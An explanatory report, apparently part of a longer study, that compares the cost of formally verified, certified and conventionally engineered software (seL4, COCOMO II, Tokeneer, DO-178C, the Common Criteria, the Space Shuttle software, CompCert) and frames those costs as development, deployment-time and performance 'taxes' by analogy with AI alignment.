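Small code changes to seL4's scheduler, the part that decides which thread runs next, required a lot of new proof. The kernel used to leave some blocked threads in its queue of threads ready to run and remove them later. In the worst case it had to remove every thread in the system at once, which could take too long for a device with strict deadlines. The new design allowed only runnable threads in the queue. The change affected almost every point where the kernel dealt with scheduling and required a new invariant covering the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues put the effort for the new proof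 at nine person-months.

On the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) described the upkeep as significant but sustainable. Most changes came from new features, simplifications and speed improvements. He called predicting the effort of repairing a proof "a bit of a black art", because many cases were easy to predict but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof. This had not happened often, partly because the team chose changes that suited the kernel's design. It would probably happen more often at a company whose customers decide what changes.

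Upkeep takes labour, but it also leaves users of the verified kernel with fewer features and slower software. The team kept some experimental features out of the kernel until they were ready for proof, and left out some speed improvements because the gains were too small to justify proving them. In alignment-tax terms, part of a development tax has become a performance tax.

Evidence from other projects supports the same conclusion but includes few cost figures. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019), a survey of proof engineering, notes that a seemingly unrelated change can break a proof, and describes tools for finding and repairing such breaks.

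There are formulas for the effort a first proof takes, but none yet for the effort of maintaining proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists as open questions how much rework comes from fixing bugs and how much from discovering new invariants partway through. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) describes a way to plan and estimate proof work without data from similar projects, and reports trying it on a single kernel.

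### COCOMO II and the price of reliability

Far more data exist on software that nobody has proved correct. COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, combines records from 161 projects with expert judgement. Its central formula is

effort = 2.94 × size^E × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₇

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. Each M is a multiplier for one characteristic of the project, such as the programmers' ability or the product's complexity, and equals 1 when that characteristic is rated "nominal". The exponent E depends on five other ratings, including how well the team works together and how familiar it is with this kind of product. E ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23, and is 1.10 when all five are nominal.

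When every rating is nominal, a program of 50,000 lines takes about 217 person-months and one of 100,000 lines takes about 465. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the effort by 2.14, compared with about four for a proof.

One of the 17 multipliers is for required reliability, which the model grades by the consequences of a failure.

| Consequence of failure | Effort multiplier |
|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 |
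| Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 |
| Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 |
| High financial loss | 1.10 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 |

If a failure of the 100,000-line program could kill someone, the estimate rises from 465 to 586 person-months, a tax of 26%. Compared with software whose failure would only be inconvenient, the tax is 54% (1.26 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.54). These figures include only the effect of required reliability. Life-critical products are often also more complex and need more documentation, and COCOMO II has separate multipliers for both, so the difference in effort between two real projects could be much larger.

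The pattern largely reverses for maintenance. The reliability multiplier is 1.23 for the least reliable software and 1.07 for the most reliable, because carelessly built programs take more work to fix and change.

COCOMO II has no separate multiplier for security. Elaine Venson, Bradford Clark and Boehm later set out to add one, arguing that existing cost models either ignored security or lacked proper validation against project data. They rate how thoroughly a project applies security practices and features, and estimate how much effort each level adds.

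All of this is far below the cost of full proof. SLOCCount's estimate for a conventionally engineered seL4 was four person-years, and a 26% premium on that would be about one person-year. The specifications and proofs took 11.5 person-years, not counting work on the reusable tools. The difference arises mainly because COCOMO II's reliability multiplier covers more careful review, more test planning and more testing. A team can stop doing these when the remaining risk seems acceptable, whereas a proof must cover every case to establish anything about the whole program. The multiplier also stays at 1.26 regardless of program size, so the gap between the two kinds of assurance widens as systems grow.

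## Matched comparisons and surveys: the same kind of work with and without formal methods

COCOMO II estimates the cost of reliability from projects that also differ in many other ways. A more direct method is to have two teams do the same job, one with formal methods and one without. Formal methods include any use of mathematics to specify, design or check software, so a team that writes a precise specification but proves nothing about its code still counts as using them. Few such comparisons exist. Their results are more favourable to formal methods than seL4's, and in some of them the formal team worked fewer hours or finished sooner than the other team.

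### Two teams, one specification

British Aerospace ran a trial of this kind on part of a security-critical system, comparing a group that used formal methods for specification and modelling with a group that did not (Larsen, Fitzgerald and Brookes, 1996, *Applying formal specification in industry*). According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, what appears to be the same trial aimed to measure how much effort design and evaluation took, how many of the customer's requirements the first design satisfied, and how quickly a team could respond when the requirements changed. Measuring these together makes sense because a specification that takes longer to write may save time later.

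Widmaier, Smidts and Huang (2000), in *Producing More Reliable Software*, recorded the hours spent in an experiment with a similar design. A customer for high-assurance software paid two companies to write the program for a security gate, which opens when someone swipes a card and types the right four-digit code. Both companies received the same specification, equivalent funding, the same deadline and the same target of 99 in every 100 uses of the gate without a serious failure. The customer had hidden two faults in the specification to see whether the companies would find them.

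One company assigned seven people, who used conventional methods. It was rated 4 out of 5 on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how well an organisation manages software development. The other company assigned two scientists, who wrote a mathematical specification and generated code from it with a tool called Specware.

| Phase | Conventional team (hours) | Formal team (hours) |
|---|---|---|
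| Requirements | 83 | 178 |
| Design | 211 | 52 |
| Implementation | 47 | 283 |
| Integration and testing | 36 | 36 |
| Management | 385 | 8 |
| Total | 762 | 557 |

The formal team used 27% fewer hours in total, a multiplier of 0.73. But about half of the conventional team's hours went into management, while the formal team did almost no management and documented its work poorly. Excluding management hours, the formal team used 46% more hours, a multiplier of 1.46.

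Researchers at the University of Maryland ran 7,000 tests on each program. The conventional one worked 56% of the time and the formal one 77%. Neither company's cost is therefore the price of a reliable gate, and nobody knows what either would have had to spend to reach 99%.

The formal team found both of the hidden faults and the conventional team found neither, which Widmaier and colleagues attribute to the extra time the formal team spent on requirements. But the formal team proved no theorems, because trouble with the code generator used up its time, so the experiment tested formal specification, not verification. Only one team used each method, so differences between the people may also explain the result. The conventional company had put a junior engineer in charge of a job that seemed easy, and the engineer got stuck with unfamiliar tools.

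In 1986 the British company Inmos began developing the T800 processor's floating-point unit, the part that does arithmetic on numbers with fractions. When Inmos realised the design would need months of testing, it started a formal development alongside the conventional one. The engineers first proved an existing arithmetic program correct, then transformed it step by step into instructions for the chip. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues report in *Formal Methods* that the formal version was finished at least three months sooner, and that each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. The counterpart of the time-to-deployment tax was therefore negative. Two bugs were later found in the unit's instructions. A translation program had introduced one and an engineer's manual optimisation the other, both after the steps the proof covered.

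### Who chooses formal methods

Students are easier to recruit than companies, so a university can compare more than one team on each side. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson published a comparison of 17 student teams, most of them pairs, that each wrote a program to simulate a set of lifts. Six teams came from a group that had volunteered for a curriculum with formal methods, and the other 11 had taken the ordinary curriculum. All six formal teams wrote programs that passed every test, compared with five of the 11 others. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis had made the programs more correct.

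Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, argued that the design could not support this conclusion. The formal students had chosen a harder curriculum, so they were probably more motivated, and they had also received more teaching. Both groups had scored similarly on a standard university entrance test, but the formal students later answered 36% more questions correctly than the average senior on a test of analytic skill in computer science. The formal students also knew that their teachers hoped formal methods would work. There is almost no record of how the other teams worked, and some may have started coding without a design.

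Berry and Tichy reconstructed the data and found the difference statistically significant, but it came from only six test cases, which cannot represent everything a set of lifts might have to do. Sobel and Clarkson also did not record how long the students worked, so the experiment gives no cost multiplier, even if formal methods did cause the better results.

Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, replied that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that others were inherent in an educational experiment. The groups were unequal because a university cannot force students to take an extra course, but the better students may still have written the better programs.

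The same problem affects evidence from industry. Berry and Tichy mention Berry's earlier suggestion that successes with formal methods may be due more to the people who choose to use them than to the methods. Such people tend to be good at finding the core of a problem and would improve almost any project. If so, a company that ordered all its programmers to use formal methods would benefit less than the published cases suggest.

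*Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997), a study of professional programmers, found less of an effect on quality. It examined an air-traffic information system of about 200,000 lines, built by Praxis, a British company that specialised in high-assurance software. Praxis's engineers had designed some modules formally and others informally. The study used more than 3,000 fault reports from before delivery and 273 from afterwards, the latter amounting to about 1.4 per thousand lines. It found "no compelling evidence that formal design techniques alone produced code of higher quality", though it concluded that formal design combined with other techniques had produced highly reliable code. However, the modules did different jobs. If the engineers used formal design for the hardest ones, a similar fault rate would be a good result.

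### Tokeneer

The US National Security Agency (NSA) later hired Praxis for a demonstration project that measured cost as well as faults. Praxis had to rebuild one component of Tokeneer, an experimental system that used smart cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure room. The rebuilt component had to meet level 5 of the seven levels in the Common Criteria, and the NSA wanted to know whether this was possible at a reasonable cost.

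Praxis wrote a specification of about 100 pages in the mathematical notation Z. The engineers then wrote the core in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada with tools for proving properties of the code. They used these tools to prove that the core was free of certain errors while running, such as reading past the end of a list, and that it had some of the required security properties. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) breaks down the effort.

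| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 |
| Requirements | 26.0 |
| Specification | 31.2 |
| Design of the core | 39.0 |
| Code and proof of the core | 75.4 |
| System test | 10.4 |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 |
| Acceptance | 7.8 |
| Total | 260.0 |

The project contains a rough comparison, although the NSA did not pay for a second, conventional team. The same engineers wrote 3,697 lines of support software to good ordinary standards, without formal methods. Barnes and colleagues report overall productivity of 38 lines a day for the core and 88 for the support software, which suggests that the core cost 2.3 times as much per line.

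That ratio is too high, because the figure of 38 lines a day comes from dividing the core's 9,939 lines by all 260 person-days, including the 41.6 spent on the support software. Without those days, productivity was about 46 lines a day and the multiplier is 1.9. This still counts all of the management, requirements and acceptance work as work on the core. Excluding that work too gives 64 lines a day and a multiplier of 1.4. During coding itself, the engineers wrote the core slightly faster than the support software, so the extra effort went into the specification, design and proof.

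Other considerations raise the multiplier. Another company, SPRE, did much of the testing, so system tests took only 4% of Praxis's effort instead of the more usual 25%. At the usual share, the project would have taken about 333 person-days. The NSA also limited the project's time, so Praxis left some activities unfinished and only estimated how much work completing them would take.

In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) also objected that repetitive code inflated the productivity figure. In one place, the programmers had written out the names of 17 log files one by one. Seventeen lines are negligible in a program of this size, so the strength of the objection depends on how often they did this.

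SPRE's tests simulated a year of use and found no faults in the core, only two omissions in the user manual. The NSA released the whole project to the public in 2008, and outside scrutiny and better tools then revealed more faults. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, counts five defects in the core, or 0.5 per thousand lines. Three of them could have made the system insecure, and one of those three would have been caught by proving the remaining security properties, which was part of the unfinished work.

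Reviewers found the most serious errors in the support software. The same people had written both parts, so differences in skill cannot explain this result as they might with the students. However, the two parts did different jobs, and Barnes, who worked on the project, had an interest in its success. A multiplier of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 for so few defects is far below the tenfold ratio between seL4's total cost and the cost of writing it alone, but Praxis proved much less about its code than the seL4 team did.

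### What the surveys can show

Between November 2007 and December 2008, Woodcock and colleagues collected data, mostly by questionnaire, on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. They asked how the methods had affected time, cost and quality.

| | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

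Among projects that reported a change in cost, savings were about five times as common as increases. But the survey did not measure how much each project saved or lost, so it cannot give a cost multiplier. A few large increases could outweigh many small savings. Most projects had no cost data or no change in cost, and several respondents said the effect on time was hard to judge.

The sample was not random either. The researchers sent an open invitation to the communities they knew, and they acknowledge that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably less likely to answer. Suppose, for example, that formal methods cut costs in 50 projects and raised them in another 50. If 40 of the teams that saved money replied but only eight of the others did, the survey would show five savings for every increase, although the true split is even. No respondent disagreed that the project had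 been a success, and none ruled out using similar methods again, which would be surprising in a typical set of industrial projects.

Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) set a stricter condition in a later survey, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. They covered more than 30 systems that had been both proved to have a stated property and put into real use. They searched the literature and circulated a questionnaire, which brought in 20 systems, ten of them relevant. The stricter condition makes the selection bias stronger in one way, because it excludes every abandoned proof. For non-public commercial systems, the researchers also had to rely on documents and interviews that often came from the developers.

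The effort figures vary widely. For the protection software of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, the survey lists 250 person-years for 150,000 lines. For software in the Eurofighter Typhoon aircraft, it lists 1.5 person-years for 35,000 lines, about a fortieth as much per line. The survey describes the verified property as functional correctness in both cases. Nobody built the same systems without proof, so the figures show that projects of this size can be finished, but they can't be used to estimate how much effort the proof added.

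### How assurance can pay for itself

A multiplier below 1 sounds impossible, since the formal team does everything the other team does and more. In practice, it also avoids some work:

net extra cost = cost of assurance − (faults found early × saving per fault) − cost of the testing it replaces

Suppose a team spends 40 person-days on a formal specification and finds 15 faults while writing it. Each fault takes half a day to correct on paper but would have taken two and a half days after coding, because programmers would have had to rewrite and retest the program. Finding the faults early saves 30 days. If the specification also makes 15 days of testing unnecessary, the team saves five days overall. With only five faults, the specification would have saved 25 days, 15 fewer than it took to write. Formal methods therefore save more work for teams whose ordinary practice lets many faults through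 than for teams that already make few mistakes.

The best evidence that formal methods reveal faults earlier concerns requirements and specifications. A Japanese company wrote a formal specification for the software of a chip that lets mobile phones act as tickets and electronic purses. The team found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, 278 of them as a direct result of the formal notation. Woodcock and colleagues report that the team caught more errors in the early phases than similar projects at the company had. Finding a fault early helps only if someone corrects it. In the gate experiment, Widmaier and colleagues estimated that the formal program's reliability could have risen from 77% to 98% if its developers had documented and removed two errors found while reviewing the requirements.

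Proof can also replace unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. For the driverless trains of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, engineers formally developed the safety-critical third of the software and ran no unit tests on it. They ran only some tests of the whole, all of them successful, and the reduced testing cut overall costs significantly. Tools completed 92% of the 27,800 proofs automatically, and people took 7.1 person-months to do the rest. For a later airport shuttle with nearly twice as much code, the manual proofs took only 4.6 person-months.

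The seL4 team predicted that a second project would be cheaper, and the American company Rockwell Collins found that its own was. It spent more than 300 hours per instruction verifying part of a processor. On the next processor, that effort fell almost tenfold because the engineers could reuse their theories and experience. But the old proof techniques stopped working on more complicated instructions, and progress slowed again.

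Most of this evidence covers projects only up to delivery or soon afterwards. One respondent to Woodcock's survey estimated that formal methods had raised design effort by about 10% and "presumably" cut maintenance costs drastically, but based the second claim on assumed fault rates for conventional software. The evidence for savings during development is better. At Philips Healthcare, Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues compared code developed using ASD, a formal design tool, with code developed by other techniques. They found that the ASD code had far fewer defects and that productivity was higher with ASD.

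The longest and largest record is for Rust, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Its compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, for instance by using memory after releasing it, and programmers get this check without writing a specification or a proof. Google has been moving new Android code from C and C++ to Rust for several years. It reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory-safety faults had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, and that their density in its Rust code was about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code.

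Google adopted Rust for security, but delivery also became faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Google also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers contributed in both languages, so differences in skill are a less likely explanation, but teams could choose Rust for the work that suited it best. For memory safety alone, the development tax on new code appears to be negative. The Rust compiler does not check whether the program does what its users want, which would require a specification.

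## Certification: what outside approval adds in money and time

Most of the teams described so far decided for themselves when their software was finished. Makers of aircraft software, and of security products for governments, usually have to convince an outside body as well. The main standards are DO-178C for the former and the Common Criteria for the latter. Estimates of how much certification multiplies the cost of aircraft software range from 1.2 to about 6 times, and most come from companies that sell help with certification.

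### How aircraft software gets approved

DO-178C grades software by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. The developer has to show that it has met each of the standard's objectives for the software's level, but can choose how to meet them. Level A has 71 objectives and Level E has none, according to the seL4 project's comparison of certification standards.

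Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, divide the development work into four steps:

1. Engineers turn the needs of the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software.
2. They design its structure and write low-level requirements, which state what each small part must do.
3. Programmers write the source code.
4. Engineers compile the code and load it onto the aircraft's computer.

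Reviewers check the result of each step against the result of the previous step, and testers check the finished program against both sets of requirements. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that the standard also specifies which objectives need an independent check at each level.

The engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The table below lists the coverage rules from Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* and applies them to this example in the last column.

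| Level | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every statement, both outcomes of each decision, and the separate effect of each condition | 3 |
| B | Every statement and both outcomes of each decision | 2 |
| C | Every statement | 1 |
| D and E | No coverage requirement | 0 |

If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the program would still pass a test with both conditions true and a test with both false. Those two tests are enough for Level B. Level A also requires tests in which only one condition is true, and these would show that the program allows reverse thrust in the air. A rule that joined ten conditions with "and" would need at least 11 tests at Level A but only two at Level B.

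### How a security product gets its certificate

The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the American scheme worked at the time. The vendor wrote a "security target", which listed the product's security functions and the level the vendor wanted. A commercial laboratory analysed the vendor's documents and tested the product against the target. A government programme called NIAP reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate. For anything above EAL4, the National Security Agency did the extra testing itself.

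Higher levels require more detailed evidence about how the vendor developed the product. In the seL4 project's summary, "semi-formal" means a restricted notation instead of free prose.

| Level | Description of functions | Design | Source code | Model of the security policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic | None | None | None |
| EAL2 | Security functions | Basic | None | None |
| EAL3 | Complete summary | Architecture | None | None |
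| EAL4 | Complete | Modules | Supplied | None |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Supplied | None |
| EAL6 | Semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Mapped fully to the design | Formal |
| EAL7 | Formal | Formal | Mapped fully to the design | Formal |

Formal models first appear at EAL6. At EAL7 the vendor must show formally that the policy, the functions and the design agree, but can link the design to the code with an informal argument. The seL4 proofs go further because they cover the code. But the standard has five other groups of requirements, including testing and vulnerability assessment, so a proof alone is not enough for a certificate.

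### The price and delay of an evaluation

Around the time of the GAO study, laboratories reported that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000–170,000 and took four to six months, and that an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000–750,000 and took one to two years. These sums appear to exclude the vendor's own labour.

Vendors also waited longer than the laboratories' figures show, because laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract and vendors from the day they decided to seek a certificate. Laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. If that preparation came before the contract, the whole process took roughly 10–12 months at EAL2 and 18–30 months at EAL4. A second evaluation could be faster and cheaper if the vendor had kept its documents up to date.

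An evaluation's price depends more on its level and scope than on what the product cost to develop. A $500,000 evaluation adds 50% to the cost of a product that took $1 million to build, but only 1% to the cost of one that took $50 million. Vendors mostly chose a cheap level. Of the 142 evaluations the American scheme had completed by July 2006, the Common Criteria portal (2006) lists 72 at EAL2.

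Delay also made certified products less useful. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions. A Cisco director said that products could be obsolete by the time they gained approval, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006). Vendors had to pay for another evaluation of each new version or have the changes checked separately.

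Some of the delay was beyond the vendor's control. NIAP lost about ten of its reviewers in 2005, and training a replacement took 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, the number of products under evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142. A staff shortage at the assessor can therefore raise the time-to-deployment tax, and the same could happen with pre-release testing of AI models.

### What aircraft certification adds

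The evidence on cost is weaker for DO-178C. In his 2014 article *Toyota's Expensive Software*, Jack Ganssle calls the data "sparse and proprietary". He reports that most experts put Level A software at about twice the cost of typical commercial firmware, the software built into devices.

The consultant Vance Hilderman gives two lower estimates. His *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) says that the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, added 20–40%. Ganssle also cites Hilderman's analysis of some 150 avionics programmes, in which Level A software cost 65% more than Level E, including certification. Synopsys' *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO178C* gives a much higher estimate of $25–100 per line for certification. Ganssle puts the cost of ordinary firmware at $20–40 per line, from specification to shipping. If certification is an additional cost, the total is 1.6 to 6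 times as high.

| Source | Comparison | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hilderman | DO-178B against uncertified software | 1.2–1.4 |
| Hilderman, cited by Ganssle | Level A against Level E | 1.65 |
| Experts, cited by Ganssle | Level A against commercial firmware | about 2 |
| Synopsys, with Ganssle's firmware price | Certified against ordinary firmware | 1.6–6 |

Hilderman has a reason to reassure potential clients that certification is affordable, while Synopsys sells a tool for reducing the cost and so benefits if that cost looks high. The 65% estimate has some independent support, since COCOMO II's 54% tax for life-critical software excludes the extra documentation.

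Verification accounted for about 70% of development costs at Airbus, according to Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) in *Formalise to automate*. Moy and Ledinot (2013), citing a NASA call for research proposals, say in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on everything else.

The tax depends on what a company would have spent without certification, so these shares don't measure it directly. Suppose verification costs $7 million and the rest of the project costs $3 million, for a total of $10 million. If the company would have spent $2 million on testing without needing a certificate, the baseline is $5 million and the multiplier is 2. Leaving that testing out of the baseline would give a multiplier of 3.3.

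Part of the extra cost goes into better engineering and part into documenting it for an assessor. Synopsys describes a project with about 1,300 requirements and one test procedure for every two to four of them, or 325 to 650 procedures in total. Engineers had to write all these documents and review them against checklists. A careful team without an assessor might run most of the same tests but keep far fewer records.

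Only one study in Ganssle's article, by Oddur Benediktsson, separates the cost of engineering from the cost of certification, and it concerns a different safety standard, IEC 61508. Excluding certification, teams with highly disciplined processes paid nothing extra to produce the best possible software, while teams with ad hoc processes paid 70% more. If the disciplined result applied to Hilderman's programmes, certification would account for the entire 65% increase. If the ad hoc result applied, engineering alone would add more than 65%. The split therefore depends heavily on how carefully a company worked before it sought a certificate.

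### Where $1,000 per line comes from

People often quote $1,000 per line as the price of software certified to EAL6. Trustworthy Systems calls this an industry rule of thumb but gives no source, and uses it to estimate that seL4 would cost $8.7 million under a traditional process.

Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance microkernel, estimated in about 2006 that its kernel's full cost was around $1,000 per line, according to Heiser's post on microkerneldude. This is similar to the rule of thumb, but Heiser led the group that published that rule, so the two figures may well be the same estimate. If so, the evidence is one company's rough estimate for one product, reported second-hand.

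Green Hills' figure of $1,000 per line also covers design, programming and testing, so certification accounts for only part of it. Heiser's post says that the unverified kernel Pistachio cost a half to a third as much as seL4, which implies about $130–200 per line. Green Hills' figure would be about 5 to 7.5 times that, but this compares a company's costs with a university's. Heiser concludes that seL4, at under $400 per line, is already much cheaper than traditional high-assurance software. The comparison favours seL4, because its figure excludes the cost of obtaining a certificate.

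### The Space Shuttle and the factor of 100

The software that flew NASA's Space Shuttle is a standard example of nearly perfect but extremely expensive code. People often say it cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary software, and some cite this figure when arguing about how long an aligned AI would take to build. NASA was the customer, not an outside regulator, but it used many of the same reviews, records and independent checks that regulators use.

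The factor of 100 does not seem to be based on any measurement, and even the cost per line varies by source. Ganssle gives about $1,000 and cites a 1995 book by Alan Davis. The blogger John D. Cook repeats $1,500 as a rumour. In an online discussion, John Magness recalled an instructor from the Shuttle software team saying that an IBM study had found $5,000.

C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff* shows how it calculates a cost of about $1,700 per line of flight code. The software group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year. The page multiplies that budget by twenty years to get $700 million, then divides by 420,000 lines.

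Both numbers in that division are open to question. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) puts the cost of the complete process of developing and checking the software at about $100 million a year. The Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that the team also maintained 1.4 million lines of support software, which built and tested the flight code and had to meet the same quality standard. The table below keeps the wiki's assumption of 20 equal years and uses Ganssle's $20–40 per line as the baseline.

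| Annual budget | Lines counted | Cost per line | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | 1.82 million, all code | $385 | 10–19 |
| $100 million | 1.82 million, all code | $1,100 | 27–55 |
| $35 million | 420,000, flight code | $1,700 | 42–83 |
| $100 million | 420,000, flight code | $4,800 | 119–238 |

The overall range includes multipliers of both 20 and 100. Adjusting for inflation would raise all the multipliers, since the budgets date from the 1990s and Ganssle's prices from 2014. A bigger problem is that the Shuttle's costs include two decades of changes, while the ordinary price covers only the work done before the product ships. NASA revised the software for each mission, and any lines that programmers later replaced added to the cost but not to the final line count. A fair baseline would be an ordinary program of similar difficulty that a team had revised for 20 years.

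The code had exceptionally few defects. Ganssle puts the rate at about one bug per 400,000 lines, and a magazine article from the time reported 17 errors in the last 11 versions. But programmers had already been correcting the code for about 15 years, so its record is weak evidence of what a new system could achieve for the same money.

The software also had dangerous faults. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) analyses errors that put crews' lives at risk. In 1992 a routine for calculating rendezvous manoeuvres failed during a mission to repair a satellite, because some of its numbers were more precise than the limits it compared them with. The crew nearly had to abandon the repair. The 1993 assessment traced the problem to faulty requirements and criticised the developers for paying little attention to unusual situations in their inspections.

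The same assessment gives the cost of a single safeguard, a figure that is rarely available. NASA paid $3.2 million a year for independent checking of the software, about 3% of the $100 million total, and planned to stop because it thought the reduction in risk did not justify the expense. The National Research Council committee disagreed, and NASA kept the checks.

### Airbus replaces tests with proofs

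In 2002 Airbus began using proof to replace some of the testing that DO-178B required. Previously, its engineers had worked out unit tests by hand from an informal description of each function, and colleagues had reviewed the tests.

With the new method, called unit proof, an engineer first writes the function's requirements in logic, stating what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. A programmer then writes the function in C. Finally, a tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirements, and an engineer examines the results.

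Unit proof also created work that testing had not. Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept it, because DO-178B did not fully recognise proof as a substitute for testing. Its engineers had to qualify the tool, show that the requirements covered everything the code could do, and check that the compiler preserved the properties they had proved. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof still took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Airbus has used it for parts of the software on the A380, A400M and A350.

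Moy and Ledinot give figures for the effort saved at another manufacturer, Dassault, but not at Airbus. Dassault's engineers used to spend about a person-month on each release showing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the flight-control software. Setting up an automated proof also took about a person-month, so the first release saved no effort. Each later release saved roughly a person-month, at least until a major change to the software required experts to revise the proof.

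Airbus later tried to extend the approach to all design and unit verification, aiming to cut their cost by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues report that the company had not reached this target by 2018. They were confident of a 50% gain on the first two projects but had no definite measurements yet. About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and tools completed about 90% of those proofs automatically once engineers had supplied some facts about the program's loops.

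Several of the people reporting these savings worked for the manufacturers or for companies that sell verification tools. Airbus also compared proof with the thorough testing that certification already required, so a company that tests lightly would save less.

### What a certificate shows

A DO-178C approval is mainly evidence that the developer followed a demanding process. Souyris and colleagues explain that the standard emphasises process because reviews and tests cannot prove that software has no errors. Testing also cannot establish a very low failure rate, because a program that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing.

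The safety record is still impressive. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. Their claim does not cover software that correctly implements bad requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, as its design allowed. We also cannot tell from the record how much of the safety comes from the standard and how much from backup systems and pilots, or how much safer Level A software is than Level B.

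NIAP officials told GAO that a Common Criteria evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that held at EAL2, evaluation alone cost between $33,000 and $85,000 per fix. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, which could benefit later products too. But a vendor could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. For example, a firewall with a flaw in its remote login could earn a certificate that did not cover remote login.

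Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought evaluation had some benefit but was "not cost-effective", according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). Nobody could check this with data, because NIAP had never collected figures on the flaws that evaluations found. Its officials said confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors made collecting them difficult. GAO recommended that NIAP consider reporting total numbers of flaws and fixes, which would not require identifying any product.

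## Speed measurements: what assured software loses when it runs

Developers pay for proof and certification mostly before a product ships. Any slowdown in the assured program, however, affects its users every time they run it. This runtime penalty is the software counterpart of the performance tax. Measurements range from a doubled processor load to proved code that runs almost twice as fast as the code it replaced.

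The proof itself does not slow the program, because it is a separate file and adds no instructions. But engineers may leave out optimisations they cannot prove correct, add checks that take time whenever the program runs, or choose a design that is easier to verify but slower or less capable.

### seL4 and the 10% limit

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages through the kernel, so message speed matters more than almost anything else. Heiser and Elphinstone write in *L4 Microkernels* (2016) that the seL4 team would tolerate messages at most 10% slower than those of the fastest kernels on the same type of processor.

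In 2009 seL4 took 224 cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, to pass a message on an ARM11 chip. OKL4, an unverified kernel from the same family, took 206 using a routine hand-written in assembly, the processor's own instructions. seL4 was about 9% slower, just within the limit, but its fast routine was not yet verified. Klein and colleagues later described a proof that the fast routine does exactly what the kernel's ordinary message routine does. By 2016 seL4 took 188 cycles, about 10% better than Heiser and Elphinstone had measured for any other kernel on that hardware.

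The proof was partly responsible for this result. Programmers tuned the routine using proved invariants that a compiler could not have derived. For instance, if an invariant guarantees that a condition always holds, the kernel does not have to check it. But seL4 also had a simpler message format than older kernels, and compilers had improved.

According to *Performance*, a page on the seL4 project's website, seL4 is now two to ten times faster than any other microkernel on key benchmarks. The page's results from 17 November 2026 include 372 cycles for a call on an ARM Cortex-A9 and 790 on an Intel Haswell processor. But these results cover no other kernels, and the developers acknowledge that independent comparisons are scarce.

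Slower messages slow a whole program by a much smaller percentage. If a program spends 5% of its time on messages, making them 10% slower adds only 0.5% to its running time.

### CompCert and the optimisations it lacks

CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows how proof can slow software down indirectly. Compilers make programs faster by rewriting them, and every rewriting step in CompCert's verified part needs a proof that it never changes what a program does. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) gives the example of inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. The idea is simple, but CompCert's version takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. CompCert's developers have therefore included fewer optimisations than other compilers offer.

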